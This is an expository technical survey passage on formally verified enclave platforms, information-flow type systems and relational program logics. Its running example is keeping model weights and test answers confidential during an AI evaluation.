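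Secure remote execution does not guarantee that the platform will run the enclave. It also does not protect data on disk from rollback, so a run counter stored there needs its own protection.

Subramanyan and colleagues prove the three properties against attackers of three strengths. The weakest sees only memory outside the enclave, and confidentiality holds against it without further conditions. A stronger attacker also sees which of its own memory locations are in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Confidentiality holds against this attacker only if no enclave address shares a cache set (a group of slots that the same addresses compete for) with an outside address. The strongest attacker also tries to read the enclave's page tables, which record the pages the enclave has touched, so the platform must also keep those tables private.

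*Refinement* then compares a real design with the abstract machine by mapping every step of the real design to a step of the abstract one, or to no step. The three properties still hold after refinement because they constrain every pair of runs, not just the set of possible outputs.

Sanctum, a processor design from MIT, passes for all three attackers. It gives each enclave its own region of memory with its own share of the last-level cache, and keeps the enclave's page tables in that region. Intel SGX passes only for the weakest attacker, because its enclaves share the last-level cache with the host, and the operating system can read their page tables.

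The models and proofs total 9,085 lines, including 935 handwritten annotations, and Boogie checks them in 260 seconds. They cover one processor core and assume that nobody physically tampers with main memory. The SGX part is based on Intel's programming manual and uses axioms for memory encryption and attestation, so it would not reveal a flaw in the chip.

### Komodo replaces the chip's enclave logic with verified code

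Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) built *Komodo* to close this gap between the manual and the implementation. Intel had published proofs about high-level models of SGX, but the researchers saw no formal connection between those models and the chip, and Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability in SGX. Komodo relies on the hardware only for memory isolation, privilege levels, a root of trust for attestation and a source of random numbers. A *monitor*, a small program that runs with more privilege than the operating system, handles everything else. They wrote the monitor in Arm assembly for TrustZone, Arm's hardware for separating a secure part of the machine from the rest, and verified it with the tool Dafny.

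The monitor records the owner and type of every protected page. The operating system can ask it to build, enter or remove an enclave, but can't access protected pages directly. The notation s ≈ s′ means that two states of the machine look the same to a given observer. By the security theorem, if s1 ≈ s2 and the monitor's handling of a single request takes s1 to t1 and s2 to t2, then t1 ≈ t2. The conclusion has the same form as the premise, so the result extends to any sequence of requests.

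For confidentiality, the observer is an operating system that also controls one of the enclaves. It sees ordinary memory, all registers except those reserved for the monitor, the type and owner of each protected page, and everything inside its own enclave. For integrity, the observer is the protected enclave, and the theorem shows that other software can't change what it sees.

Komodo's theorem allows four kinds of declassification, each through an axiom that applies only at a specific point. They cover the type of exception that ended the enclave's run, the enclave's choice to exit and its return value, and the pages it allocated or freed. The theorem makes no assumption about the code inside an enclave, so a scoring program that returned the first answer as its exit value would leak that answer without violating the theorem. The evaluator therefore still needs a proof about the program.

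Komodo also blocks the page-fault attack, because the operating system can't cause faults in an enclave. This is partly because Komodo does not yet let the operating system move enclave pages to disk and back. Other side channels, such as caches, are out of scope. Ferraiuolo and colleagues trust Dafny and its solver, the assembler, the linker, the bootloader and their model of the Arm processor. The monitor runs on one core. Their prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, which lacks the required memory isolation, so the prototype is not secure against a hostile operating system.

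The bugs they found are good evidence of the value of this kind of proof. They first wrote an unverified monitor with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. One of its operations sets up an enclave from two free pages. The code checked that both pages were free but not that they were different, a mistake they noticed only when the proof failed. The bugs they found later, when running the verified version, were all in trusted or underspecified parts. One was in the tool that printed the assembly code, and others involved missing memory barriers and inconsistent cache settings.

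### VeriSMo and the page swap

An AMD SEV-SNP enclave is a whole virtual machine, and the processor provides privilege levels within it so that a small security module can run with more privilege than the guest operating system. The module handles jobs that a hypervisor used to do, such as managing keys and measuring software, without exposing them to the host's hypervisor. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) wrote such a module in Rust and verified it with Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs.

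This is difficult because the hypervisor still assigns physical memory. The processor keeps a table that records, for each physical page, which virtual machine owns it, at which address, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The hypervisor can reassign a page at any time, which cancels the acceptance. The module also runs on several processors at once, so its concurrent executions must not interfere with each other.

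Zhou and colleagues handle these two problems in separate layers. The upper layer is a model of the machine with three actors: the module, the guest operating system and the hypervisor. The guest and the hypervisor may do anything that the hardware allows, while the module must meet a stated condition before each sensitive instruction. Two theorems follow:

- **Confidentiality.** If the module can read a secret at some address, and the guest or the hypervisor reads any address that leads to the same physical memory, the result is ciphertext.
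- **Integrity.** After any sequence of moves by the guest and the hypervisor, a read by the module from its private memory either returns the original value or fails.

The lower layer proves that the Rust code meets those conditions. Code can use a piece of memory only while it holds a matching permission, and Rust's ownership rules stop two processors from holding the same permission at once. The permissions exist only in the proof and add no overhead when the program runs.

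These two theorems cover only what a direct read returns, which is less than full noninterference. To address indirect leaks from the module's own code, Zhou and colleagues attach to each variable the set of values an outsider would consider possible. The verifier rejects any comparison between values that are not public and any memory address that depends on a secret.

The proof exposed an attack that AMD's module design did not account for. It requires a guest operating system and a hypervisor to cooperate. Let K be the physical page that holds the module's secret key, and G an address belonging to the guest.

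1. The guest asks the module to share the page at G with the hypervisor. The module agrees and cancels its acceptance of the page.
2. The hypervisor changes the mapping so that G now leads to K.
3. The guest asks the module to make G private again. The module accepts the page and gives the guest access to it, assuming that it holds the guest's old data.

The guest can now read the key. The hardware would detect the swap only when the module next used the key's original address. The fix is to erase a page after accepting it and before handing it over. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. Early versions of COCONUT SVSM, a later project that reused much of AMD's code, still had the flaw.

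The whole proof takes about six minutes to check on a 32-core machine, and the module's proof and specification together are about twice as long as its code. Zhou and colleagues trust the processor, their model of AMD's instructions, a cryptographic library, Verus and the Rust compiler. Physical attacks are out of scope.

For the scoring program, this proof would cover one layer of a virtual-machine enclave. It shows that the hypervisor gets only ciphertext from the virtual machine's private memory. But it treats the guest operating system as an attacker and does not show whether that system protects the scoring program from other software in the same virtual machine.

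### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Komodo and VeriSMo are research systems, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since put a verified isolation layer into its commercial cloud. This layer, the Nitro Isolation Engine, is a small Rust program that runs beneath the rest of AWS's hypervisor on servers with its Graviton5 processors. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) announced the proof in December 2025, when the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. By mid-2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the total at about 330,000. According to Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

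Mulligan describes the confidentiality theorem as "indistinguishability preservation", apart from information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. As in Komodo's theorem, two states that look alike to an observer still look alike after the engine acts. Integrity is a property of single runs, and means that an operation on one virtual machine never changes another's private state. The proof also establishes functional correctness, so each operation does what its specification describes, and rules out crashes and memory errors.

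The proofs cover less than the December announcement suggests. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong and colleagues list what is covered as the core calls that manage virtual machines, guest power management, some utility calls and some memory-fault handling. The proofs do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs and network cards. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, gives a similar account and adds that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS verified the engine's locks and other concurrency primitives separately, using Iris and Verus.

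Chong and colleagues call their observer "expansive" but don't specify whether it can see caches or timing, which matters a great deal for side channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes limits on the resources that customers share, but these are a design measure, not a theorem.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists, as one of AWS's aims, running AI models without exposing their inputs or weights to operators. A model owner or evaluator who wanted to rely on the proof would need to read its theorem and its definition of the observer. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

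### seL4

The Nitro team names seL4 as one of its inspirations. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only basic operating-system services such as memory management and message passing. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce an information-flow policy between partitions, which are groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart. They assume that all programs in all partitions are malicious and collude, and that the attacker knows the system's full code and configuration.

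They proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel, then carried it over to the C code by refinement, using an earlier proof that the code implements the specification. That earlier proof took about 25 person-years. They estimate that working on the specification cut the effort for the information-flow proof by roughly a factor of ten.

The theorem is a variant of noninterference that permits only the flows listed in the policy. It covers *storage channels*, in which one program changes state that another can read, and logical time, meaning the order of events. It excludes fine-grained hardware timing, which in practice includes leaks through caches. The theorem also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and the kernel's assembly code are correct, that the machine has one processor and is physically secure, and that devices do not access memory directly.

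The proof showed which features partitions must not share, but it uncovered no leak that required a change to the kernel's code. Ordinary two-way message passing, for instance, lets the receiver signal back to the sender, so partitions have to use one-way notifications and shared memory. Each partition also runs for a fixed slice of time, so the schedule does not reveal how busy the others are. But a program can overrun its slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ends, which leaves a timing channel that Murray and colleagues describe but do not close.

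Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced on 21 August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. The original proof was for the older ARMv6 and ARMv7 chips. In June, Proofcraft also verified a scheduler that lets a system switch between fixed schedules, for example one for starting up and one for normal operation. Until then, the information-flow proof had required a single schedule compiled into the kernel.

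seL4 and the Nitro engine differ from SGX in who has to be trusted. SGX is supposed to protect an enclave from whatever operating system is on the machine. seL4 is itself the operating-system kernel, so its theorem helps the evaluator only if the evaluator can confirm that seL4 is what is running. Inside a virtual-machine enclave, for instance, the measurement could include it.

### What each attacker can see

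The table lists what the attacker observes in each proof and whether the proof covers cache leaks, timing leaks, and physical attacks on memory.

| Proof | What the attacker sees | Caches | Timing | Physical attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moat's model of SGX | All memory outside the enclave, after every step | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Abstract platform, SGX | Memory outside the enclave | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
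| Abstract platform, Sanctum | The same, plus which outside locations are in the cache, plus page mappings | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Komodo | Ordinary memory, registers, page types and owners, exception type, one enclave of its own | Excluded | Excluded | Left to hardware, which the prototype lacks |
| VeriSMo | Whatever the hypervisor or guest gets by reading memory | Not modelled, but the module's own code may not compare secrets or use them as addresses | Same as for caches | Excluded |
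| Nitro Isolation Engine | Described as "expansive" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| seL4, original proof | State that other partitions can reach, and the order of events | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Only the Sanctum proof covers caches, and none of the proofs is known to cover how long an operation takes. A scoring program can therefore satisfy its own theorem on any of these platforms and still leak through timing. Hardware can help by giving each enclave its own share of the cache, but most of the remedies are changes to the program.

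### Microcode and GPU firmware

A platform proof stops at some layer, and everything below that layer must be trusted. For SGX, that layer is very close to the program. Ferraiuolo and colleagues cite an analysis of Intel's patents which concludes that SGX's enclave instructions run entirely in microcode, the processor's internal code for carrying out complex instructions, which Intel does not publish. The closest proofs are Intel's own, which cover models of SGX and of its concurrent operations. They can find mistakes in the design, but an error in the microcode could still break the isolation.

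Firmware that a vendor publishes is easier to verify. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof for the Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that isolates virtual machines in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. Such a proof moves the boundary of what must be trusted down a layer, from the firmware to the processor beneath it.

GPUs are a larger problem for AI evaluations, since large models usually run on them. A GPU has its own memory and firmware, and it reads and writes main memory directly. None of the proofs in the table includes one. The Nitro proof does not yet cover PCI devices, the original seL4 proof forbids direct memory access by devices, and the abstract platform would need an extended attacker model to handle it. If the scoring program sends W and T to a GPU, the model owner and the evaluator have to trust the GPU's hardware and firmware to keep both secret, in addition to everything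 the processor's proof assumes.

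## Checking information flow with type systems

A platform proof does not cover the scoring program itself, which must not write anything that depends on W or T to memory the host can read, except through a declared release. A *security type system* can check this automatically. An ordinary type checker rejects code that multiplies a number by a word. A security type checker also labels every variable, for example as public or secret, and rejects code that could move a secret into a public variable. It analyzes the code without running it, so one check covers all inputs.

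### Labels and rules

The labels form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label above both. A program with one kind of secret needs only two labels, public and secret, with public below secret. The scoring program handles secrets from two parties, so it needs four: {} for public data, {W} for data that depends on the weights, {T} for data that depends on the test, and {W, T} for data that depends on both. Data may move only to a place whose label contains the data's label. The model owner's connection has the label {W}, because the owner already knows W. The evaluator's connection has {T}, and host memory has {}.

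A program creates an *explicit flow* when it copies a secret, as in `out = answer_key[1]`, and an *implicit flow* when it branches on one, as in `if answer_key[1] == "C": out = 1`. To catch implicit flows, the checker keeps a *program-counter label*, or pc, which records which secrets determined whether the program reached the current line.

The usual rules, which Ching and Zhang also use as the base of their system, are short:

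- An expression's label combines the labels of all the variables in it.
- `x = e` passes if the label of x contains both the label of e and pc.
- For `if e`, the checker adds the label of e to pc, checks both branches, and then restores pc.
- For `while e`, it treats the loop body like a branch.
- Sending e to a party passes if the label of that party's connection contains both the label of e and pc.

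### The scoring loop, line by line

Here is the loop, with W labelled {W}, `question` and `key` labelled {T}, `a` and `count` labelled {W, T}, and `i` public:

```
1  count = 0
2  i = 1
3  while i <= 1000:
4      a = answer(W, question[i])
5      if a == key[i]:
6          count = count + 1
7      i = i + 1
8  send_to_model_owner(count)
```

| Line | Label of the value | pc | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
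| 1, 2 | {} | {} | Pass, since a constant may go anywhere |
| 3 | {} | {} | Passes, and pc stays {} because the condition is public |
| 4 | {W, T} | {} | Passes, since `a` has the same label |
| 5 | {W, T} | {} | Passes, and pc becomes {W, T} for line 6 |
| 6 | {W, T} | {W, T} | Passes, since `count` has the label {W, T} |
| 7 | {} | {} | Passes, since the branch is over and pc is {} again |
| 8 | {W, T} | {} | Fails, since the model owner's connection has only {W} |

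Labelling `count` as public only moves the error from line 8 to line 6. Although `count + 1` reads nothing secret, the program reaches line 6 only when the model's answer matches the key, so pc is secret there.

The honest fix is to replace line 8 with two lines:

```
8  score = declassify(count)
9  send_to_model_owner(score)
```

At run time, `declassify` is an ordinary assignment, but it is the only point where the checker lets the label drop from {W, T} to {}. A reviewer who trusts the type system therefore needs to inspect only the program's one declassification.

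### The soundness theorem

A type system is *sound* if every program it accepts is secure. For programs without declassification, "secure" here means that noninterference holds for each observer and every pair of runs that both finish.

The standard proof compares two runs whose starting memories agree on the observer's variables and shows that the memories still agree after every step. An assignment to one of those variables can use only data the observer may see, so both runs store the same value. If a branch depends on a secret, the runs may take different sides. But pc then contains that secret, so neither side can change a variable the observer sees or send the observer anything, and the memories still agree on the observer's variables when the two sides meet again.

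When a program does declassify, the proof typically gives gradual release instead, under which the observer learns nothing between the marked releases.

### Putting the secrets in enclaves

This theorem covers an observer who sees only what the program sends, but an operating system can read `key` directly from memory, whatever its label. *Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies using Enclaves* (Gollamudi and Chong, 2016) added enclaves to the type system to address this. It defines IMPE, a minimal programming language for proofs, with commands to run a block of code inside a numbered enclave and to destroy, or "kill", an enclave. Secret data must stay in enclaves, and code that uses it must run in the enclave that holds it.

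They prove security against three attackers, but only partly against the strongest:

| Attacker | Powers | Example | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Sees the program's output | Network monitoring | Full |
| Active outside enclaves | Can also change anything outside enclaves | Malware | Full |
| Active inside enclaves | Can also change enclave memory | An exploited bug in enclave code | Only for attacks that start after the program has killed the enclaves holding the data it must erase |

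The partial guarantee is useful when the test data T should not persist after the run. If the scoring program keeps T in its own enclave and kills that enclave once it has the score, a bug exploited later can't expose T.

Gollamudi and Chong argue against putting a whole program in one enclave to avoid deciding what to place there, because this makes the parties trust more code and keeps secrets in memory until the program ends. They instead start from a program that does not mention enclaves, turn the placement rules into constraints, and use a solver to find a placement that satisfies them, such as the one with the fewest statements inside enclaves.

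Gollamudi and Chong also support delimited release, which limits what a program may declassify. Bembenek, Tsai and Zigmond explain in *Better Trust Zone* that this requires a declassified expression to read only memory that never changes, so that it has the same value at the end of the run as at the start. The restriction prevents a program from overwriting its secrets before releasing them, but it also rules out `declassify(count)`, because `count` changes. The programmer would have to write the entire score, including the model's arithmetic, as one expression over W and T.

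Gollamudi and Chong proved their theorems on paper. Bembenek and colleagues formalized a simplified version of IMPE in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq, leaving out erasure, the killing of enclaves, and pointers stored in memory. They model two runs of a program at once, each from its own starting memory, and store a pair of values wherever the runs differ. They show that pairs occur only in secret locations inside enclaves, so an attacker who rewrites all the code outside the enclaves cannot output a value that differs between the runs.

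This work exposed several mistakes in the paper proof. One rule, for instance, let a `while` loop run its body at most once. Bembenek and colleagues concluded that the general argument was right, but their own proof assumes several facts as axioms, including one about how values get into registers. They believed they could prove that one, but only by reworking the whole model. The checker accepts axioms without proof, so an error in one could undermine the theorem.

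### SIR and the problems of compiled code

Real programs have features that IMPE does not model. Compilers for C, C++ and Rust commonly translate source code into an intermediate language called LLVM IR. It lets a program compute arbitrary memory addresses, and it has jumps between blocks of instructions instead of `if` and `while`. Both features break the usual typing rules. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson et al., 2026) introduces SIR, a typed version of LLVM IR designed to handle both.

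Pointers are a problem because a label describes what a pointer should point to, while arithmetic can make it point elsewhere. A program can exploit this even if every line passes the type rules:

1. Store a public pointer in public memory.
2. Read the same bytes back as a public integer.
3. Copy the integer into a secret variable, which the rules always allow.
4. Convert it back into a pointer, which now has the type of a pointer to secret data.
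5. Write the answer key through it.

The key ends up in public memory. Nuzzo and colleagues show that a check coarser than the exact bounds of each object is enough to prevent this. SIR splits the stack and the heap into a public region and a secret region, for example with addresses 0 to 4,999 public and 5,000 to 9,999 secret. The program stops if pointer arithmetic starts in one region and ends in the other. It also stops if it loads a pointer that is stored in one region and points to the other, which blocks the trick above at step 4 or 5. An overflow within a region can still corrupt data there.

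In the one-time-password program that copied too many bytes to the host, the ciphertext would be in the public region and the key in the secret one, so the oversized copy would stop at the boundary between the two regions.

Jumps make checking harder because the code no longer marks where a branch ends. After line 5 of the scoring loop, pc contains {W, T}. Unless these labels are removed, line 7 fails the check because it changes the public variable `i`. If `i` is labelled secret instead, the loop condition on line 3 also becomes secret. Everything after the loop then depends on that condition, so the checker rejects the final message even though the score has been declassified.

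SIR solves this with *postdominators*. A block postdominates a branch if every path from the branch to the end of the function passes through it. SIR adds "secret until block b" to pc instead of plain "secret", where b is the branch's nearest postdominator. The checker removes that part of pc when it reaches b. In the scoring loop, b is the block containing line 7, so `i` stays public. Each nested branch adds its own part, which the checker removes at that branch's nearest postdominator.

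Nuzzo and colleagues prove that a well-typed SIR program satisfies noninterference if it declassifies nothing, and gradual release if it declassifies data. In both theorems, the observer sees only the public regions.

### SIREN and SPLITR

SIREN extends SIR with enclaves and a stronger attacker that can read all memory outside the enclaves regardless of label, as a compromised operating system could. No location outside an enclave may have a secret label, and any instruction that handles secret data must run inside an enclave.

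These placement rules are not sufficient, since enclave code can write to host memory. For example, an instruction that runs inside the enclave and stores `key[1]` through a host pointer satisfies the placement rules, and only the label rules reject it. Secrets can also leak through registers, because SGX does not clear them when a program leaves an enclave. SIREN therefore requires the code to name each value that survives the exit, and the type rules check its label. SIREN also models calls from the enclave to the host, which SGX programs need for every file or network operation. It marks which functions an enclave may call this way, to stop the host from re-entering the enclave at an unsafe moment.

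SIREN's attacker reads host memory but does not write to it during the run, whereas the host in *Moat* can write arbitrary values to it. SIREN's theorem therefore does not cover a host that changes the number of questions from 1,000 to 1 after the program has checked it, and so obtains the score for question 1 alone.

The translation from SIR to SIREN first gives every instruction and pointer an unknown location, either the host or an enclave, and writes down constraints on these locations. An instruction must run in an enclave if pc is secret there. A pointer to secret data must point into an enclave, and only code in that enclave may use it. A conditional jump and its targets must share a location. A solver then chooses the locations, and the translation inserts the instructions that enter and leave enclaves.

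Nuzzo and colleagues prove that the translation preserves types, so a well-typed SIR program becomes a well-typed SIREN program. The security theorems for SIREN then apply to the result, and nobody has to check the chosen arrangement by hand. They don't prove that the translated program computes the same answers, so a translation that made every scoring run report 0 would satisfy the theorem.

Their tool for this, SPLITR, currently uses a single enclave. It represents each instruction as a node in a graph and finds the minimum cut between the host side and the enclave side. The user chooses whether the cut minimizes the amount of code in the enclave, the number of transitions into and out of it, a mixture of the two, or the amount of data crossing the boundary.

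A companion tool, Inferno, infers the labels from marks that a developer places where secrets enter the program, such as on the private-key argument of a decryption function. It needed at most one mark per secrecy level and took under ten minutes on each of the 13 test programs. The largest, the cryptographic library OpenSSL, has 425,953 LLVM instructions, fewer than 1% of them secret.

Choosing the partition with the fewest transitions reduced them substantially:

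| Program | Transitions with another objective | Fewest transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-time password | 53 | 1 |
| Graph search | 137 | 17 |
| OpenSSL | 393 | 187 |

For the one-time-password program, the smallest enclave held 635 instructions and required 53 crossings. Another version held 733 instructions, about 15% more trusted code, and required only one crossing.

The effect on speed varied a lot. OpenSSL took between 0.88 and 1.74 times its ordinary running time, depending on the objective. Short programs ran about 40 times slower because starting an enclave takes longer than the work they do. One machine-learning program ran 120 times slower because it wrote log messages. Logging has to go through the host, and separating it from the computation meant copying large amounts of data back and forth. A scoring program that logged after every question could have the same problem.

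SPLITR does not insert the region checks that the theorems rely on, which Nuzzo and colleagues leave to future work. In a program that SPLITR has partitioned, an oversized copy could therefore still start in public data and continue into a key. SPLITR also treats exceptions, global variables and atomic operations permissively instead of checking them fully, and inference software uses atomic operations to coordinate its threads.

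Partitioning matters most on SGX, where an enclave can't make system calls. A virtual-machine enclave can run the whole program along with an operating system, so the parties could skip the search for an efficient partition, but they would still need the label rules.

### Moat checks the binary itself

A proof about LLVM code still depends on the compiler that produces the machine code. *Moat*, the verifier by Sinha and colleagues, works on the finished x86 binary. Machine code has no variable declarations, and the same register may hold a secret at one point and a public number at another. So *Moat* computes the labels itself, for every register and every byte of memory, at each point in the program.

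*Moat* translates the binary into a simple verification language and adds a true-or-false *ghost variable* for each register and memory byte. The ghost variable is true if the value may depend on a secret, and each assignment updates it. Another ghost variable serves as pc. Before each write, *Moat* inserts an assertion that data going outside the enclave is not secret. The Boogie verifier turns the whole program into one logical formula, and Z3 checks whether any assertion can fail. Z3 is an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and arrays.

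This makes *Moat* more precise than the simple rules. Suppose that `mode` is a public number in enclave memory:

```
if mode == 1: buf = key[1]
else: buf = 0
if mode == 2: send(buf)
```

The program never sends the key, because no value of `mode` leads to both the copy and the message. A type system that gives `buf` one fixed label must label it secret, so it rejects line 3. *Moat* is *path-sensitive*, meaning it checks each feasible path separately, so it accepts the program. If `mode` were in host memory, the host could change it from 1 to 2 between the copy and the message, and *Moat* would report that run as a leak.

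*Moat* also has rules for the SGX instructions. For example, the instruction that fetches an enclave's storage key writes 16 bytes, and *Moat* marks exactly those as secret. When execution leaves the enclave, every register must hold public data. Programmers need to mark only where secrets first appear and which outputs are safe to release.

Sinha and colleagues tested it on four programs:

| Program | Machine instructions | Proof time | Annotations |
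| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notary that numbers and signs documents | 147 | 3.2 seconds | 2 |
| One-time password client | 188 | 9.9 seconds | 4 |
| Encrypted instant messaging | 251 | 7.8 seconds | 7 |
| Sum over an encrypted database | 575 | 55 seconds | 9 |

The instruction counts exclude the cryptographic library, which *Moat* assumes is correct. The database program has 2.3 times as many instructions as the messaging program but took seven times as long to verify.

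*Moat* cannot handle larger programs mainly because it builds a single formula with no loops or calls. It copies most functions into their callers and repeats each loop body up to a fixed number of times. An added assertion ensures that no run needs more repetitions, so this does not miss leaks, but the formula grows with the work the program does. Sinha and colleagues had to replace even simple memory-copying routines with trusted descriptions because the loops in those routines were too slow to verify. The scoring loop would become 1,000 copies of the model's computation, which is at least 8 trillion multiplications with 8 billion weights and a single pass per question.

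Sinha and colleagues considered joining a program to a copy of itself, but found it awkward to express that the host acts identically in both copies. Instead, they gave a machine-checked proof that any program whose assertions all hold is confidential. *Moat* assumes that attackers can't hijack the program's jumps, so other defences have to prevent this.

### Labels that change while the program runs

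Fixed labels can't express that the score may leave only after the last question. In the Rust-based system by Ching and Zhang, a label can contain a condition, such as "secret until `done`, then public". The program switches `done` on with a special command, and each output lists the events that must have happened before it:

```
output(public, count, using done)
```

The type checker uses the listed events to decide whether the output is allowed, and the program checks them again at run time. If `done` is off, the output does nothing, so a programmer who places the output too early loses the message instead of leaking it. Someone still has to list the right events, and Ching and Zhang leave automating that to later work.

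The program may switch an event on or off only where the pc label is public. Otherwise it could switch `done` on only if the model scored above 500, and any message that appeared would reveal that it had.

The standard soundness argument fails here because it requires the two memories to agree on all public variables after every step. When `done` switches on, `count` becomes public, but its value may differ between the two runs. Ching and Zhang instead pick one label at a time and, after each step, require agreement only on the variables that data with that label can't flow to at that point. As events occur, variables can leave this group but none can join it, so the agreement lasts. They give this proof on paper.

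However, the system does not suit the scoring program as it stands. The rules forbid moving data that is always secret into a variable that will become public, since that would eventually release it. For `count` to become public after `done`, W and the answer key must have labels that become public after `done` too. The program could then send the whole key after `done`. An auction can publish its bids after the close, but the evaluator wants the key to stay secret forever.

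### Safe programs rejected, leaky programs accepted

The systems differ in what they check and in how far anyone has checked their soundness proofs:

| System | Applies to | What the attacker can do | Soundness proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPE | A minimal language | Read and change everything outside enclaves, and in some cases enclave memory | On paper, with a Coq proof of a simplified version that relies on axioms |
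| SIR and SIREN | A model of LLVM IR | Read all host memory | On paper |
| *Moat* | x86 binaries | Read and change all host memory at every step | Machine-checked |
| Ching and Zhang | A minimal language, with a Rust prototype | See the program's outputs | On paper |

These type systems all reject some safe programs, because they track which variables an expression uses instead of what it computes. `send(key[1] - key[1])` always sends 0, but the type system labels its argument secret. A programmer can usually rewrite such code or add a declassification, though rewriting takes effort and each declassification adds a line for reviewers to inspect.

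Programs that fail to finish are a more serious gap. The theorems for SIR and SIREN compare only runs that both end, and *Moat*'s guarantee assumes that the program terminates. The usual rules accept the earlier program that tries every possible answer key, sends "still working" after each wrong guess, and loops forever on the right one. They accept it because the endless loop inside the branch sends nothing, and the message comes after the branch, where pc is public again. SIR's region checks add a smaller leak of this kind, since a secret-dependent index that crosses a boundary stops the program, and the host sees it stop.

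These checks also leave memory-access patterns largely unprotected. SIR lets a program index a table in the secret region with a secret number, and a host that watches page faults could learn which entry the program read. *Moat* rejects any load or store whose address depends on a secret, which is stricter than its theorem requires. But it allows branches on secrets, and the two sides of a branch may touch different pages. Constant-time code avoids both secret-dependent addresses and secret-dependent branches, and enforcing this requires further rules.

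The most important limitation for the scoring program is that a label records whether a value depends on a secret, but not what the value is. The checker treats `declassify(count)` and `declassify(key)` alike because both make a secret value public. When Inferno's constraints conflict, for instance because a public function calls a secret one, it offers the developer three repairs, including declassifying the function's result. A developer in a hurry could pick that option and produce a program that passes every check but sends the answer key to the model owner. Ruling out this error requires proving that the released value equals score(W, T), which can't be done with labels alone.

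## Proving that only the declared result is released

Proving that the program releases only the score means showing that any two runs with the same score send the same message, whatever else differs between them.

### Running a program beside its copy

*Self-composition* runs a program C and then a renamed copy C′ as one program. This lets us prove a claim about two runs with ordinary *Hoare logic*, the standard method for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds when it finishes. Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, finds the idea, which later researchers rediscovered, in a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

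Self-composition can in principle prove any true claim of this kind that Hoare logic can express. It is laborious in practice because the proof must describe exactly what C computed after C finishes and before C′ starts, as *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) points out. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes an early trial by Terauchi and Aiken, who found that automatic tools could not handle many realistic programs in this form and blamed the redundancy of the doubled program.

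A *product program* reduces the work by interleaving the copies so that matching steps run together. Naumann gives the example of a loop that computes the factorial of x by multiplying z by y and counting y down to zero, where the goal is to show that a larger x never gives a smaller result. If the copies run one after the other, the proof has to establish that each result is a factorial and then use a fact about factorials. If the loops run in step, the proof only needs to show that y ≤ y′ and z ≤ z′ after each round.

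A *relational program logic* has rules for the pair of programs directly, so nobody has to build the product. Its basic statement is

C | C′ : R ≈ S,

which means that if R relates the two starting states and both programs finish, S relates the two final states. To prove something about a pair of loops, one picks a relation Q, called the invariant, under which both loops continue or stop together. One then shows that a round of both bodies preserves Q.

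Another rule lets one copy of the program advance while the other waits. The proof for the scoring program needs this rule if the model writes out its reasoning, since one set of weights may produce 40 tokens on a question and another 200.

Security types are a special case of relational logic. *Coupling proofs are probabilistic product programs* (2016) recounts that Nick Benton, who introduced the name relational Hoare logic in 2004, embedded an information-flow type system in his logic. The label "public" on a variable x becomes the relation x = x′, meaning that x has the same value in both runs. A relational logic can also express relations weaker than equality, and the proof for the scoring program needs one.

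### Equal scores, equal outputs

The evaluator's formula compares two runs on the same test T with different weights W and W′ that get the same score. The code is:

```
count = 0
i = 1
while i <= 1000:
    a = answer(W, question[i])
    if a == key[i]: count = count + 1
    i = i + 1
send(count)
```

The equality count = count′ is not an invariant, even when the scores are equal. If W gets only question 1 right and W′ gets only question 2 right, the counts differ after question 1.

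Let rest(W, i) be the number of questions from i to 1,000 that W answers correctly. Then rest(W, 1) is the whole score, and rest(W, 1001) is 0. This invariant works:

i = i′, 1 ≤ i ≤ 1001, and count + rest(W, i) = count′ + rest(W′, i).

1. **At the start,** both counts are 0 and i is 1, so the equation reduces to score(W, T) = score(W′, T). The evaluator's formula assumes exactly this.
2. **The loops stay in step** because i = i′.
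3. **In each round,** a correct answer raises that run's count by one and lowers its rest by one. A wrong answer changes neither. Both sides of the equation therefore keep their values, whichever run is right or wrong.
4. **At the end,** i is 1001 and both rests are 0, so count = count′ and the runs send the same number.

For the model owner's formula, W stays fixed and the tests T and T′ differ. The same invariant works once rest also depends on the test. If the last line were `send(key[1])`, the proof would fail because it would need key[1] = key′[1], which does not follow from equal scores.

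The proof assumes nothing about the model except that `answer` always finishes, returns the same option whenever it gets the same weights and question, changes no variable except `a`, and sends nothing. The parties can even define answer(W, q) as whatever the routine returns, because even if the routine is badly written or rigged, the program releases only a count between 0 and 1,000 as long as the routine meets these conditions.

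### Verdeca: trace every leak to an assumption, then audit it

Real programs also use pointers and threads, and release data before they finish. In *Assume but Verify*, Murray and colleagues present Verdeca, a verifier for concurrent C programs that deliberately release some secrets.

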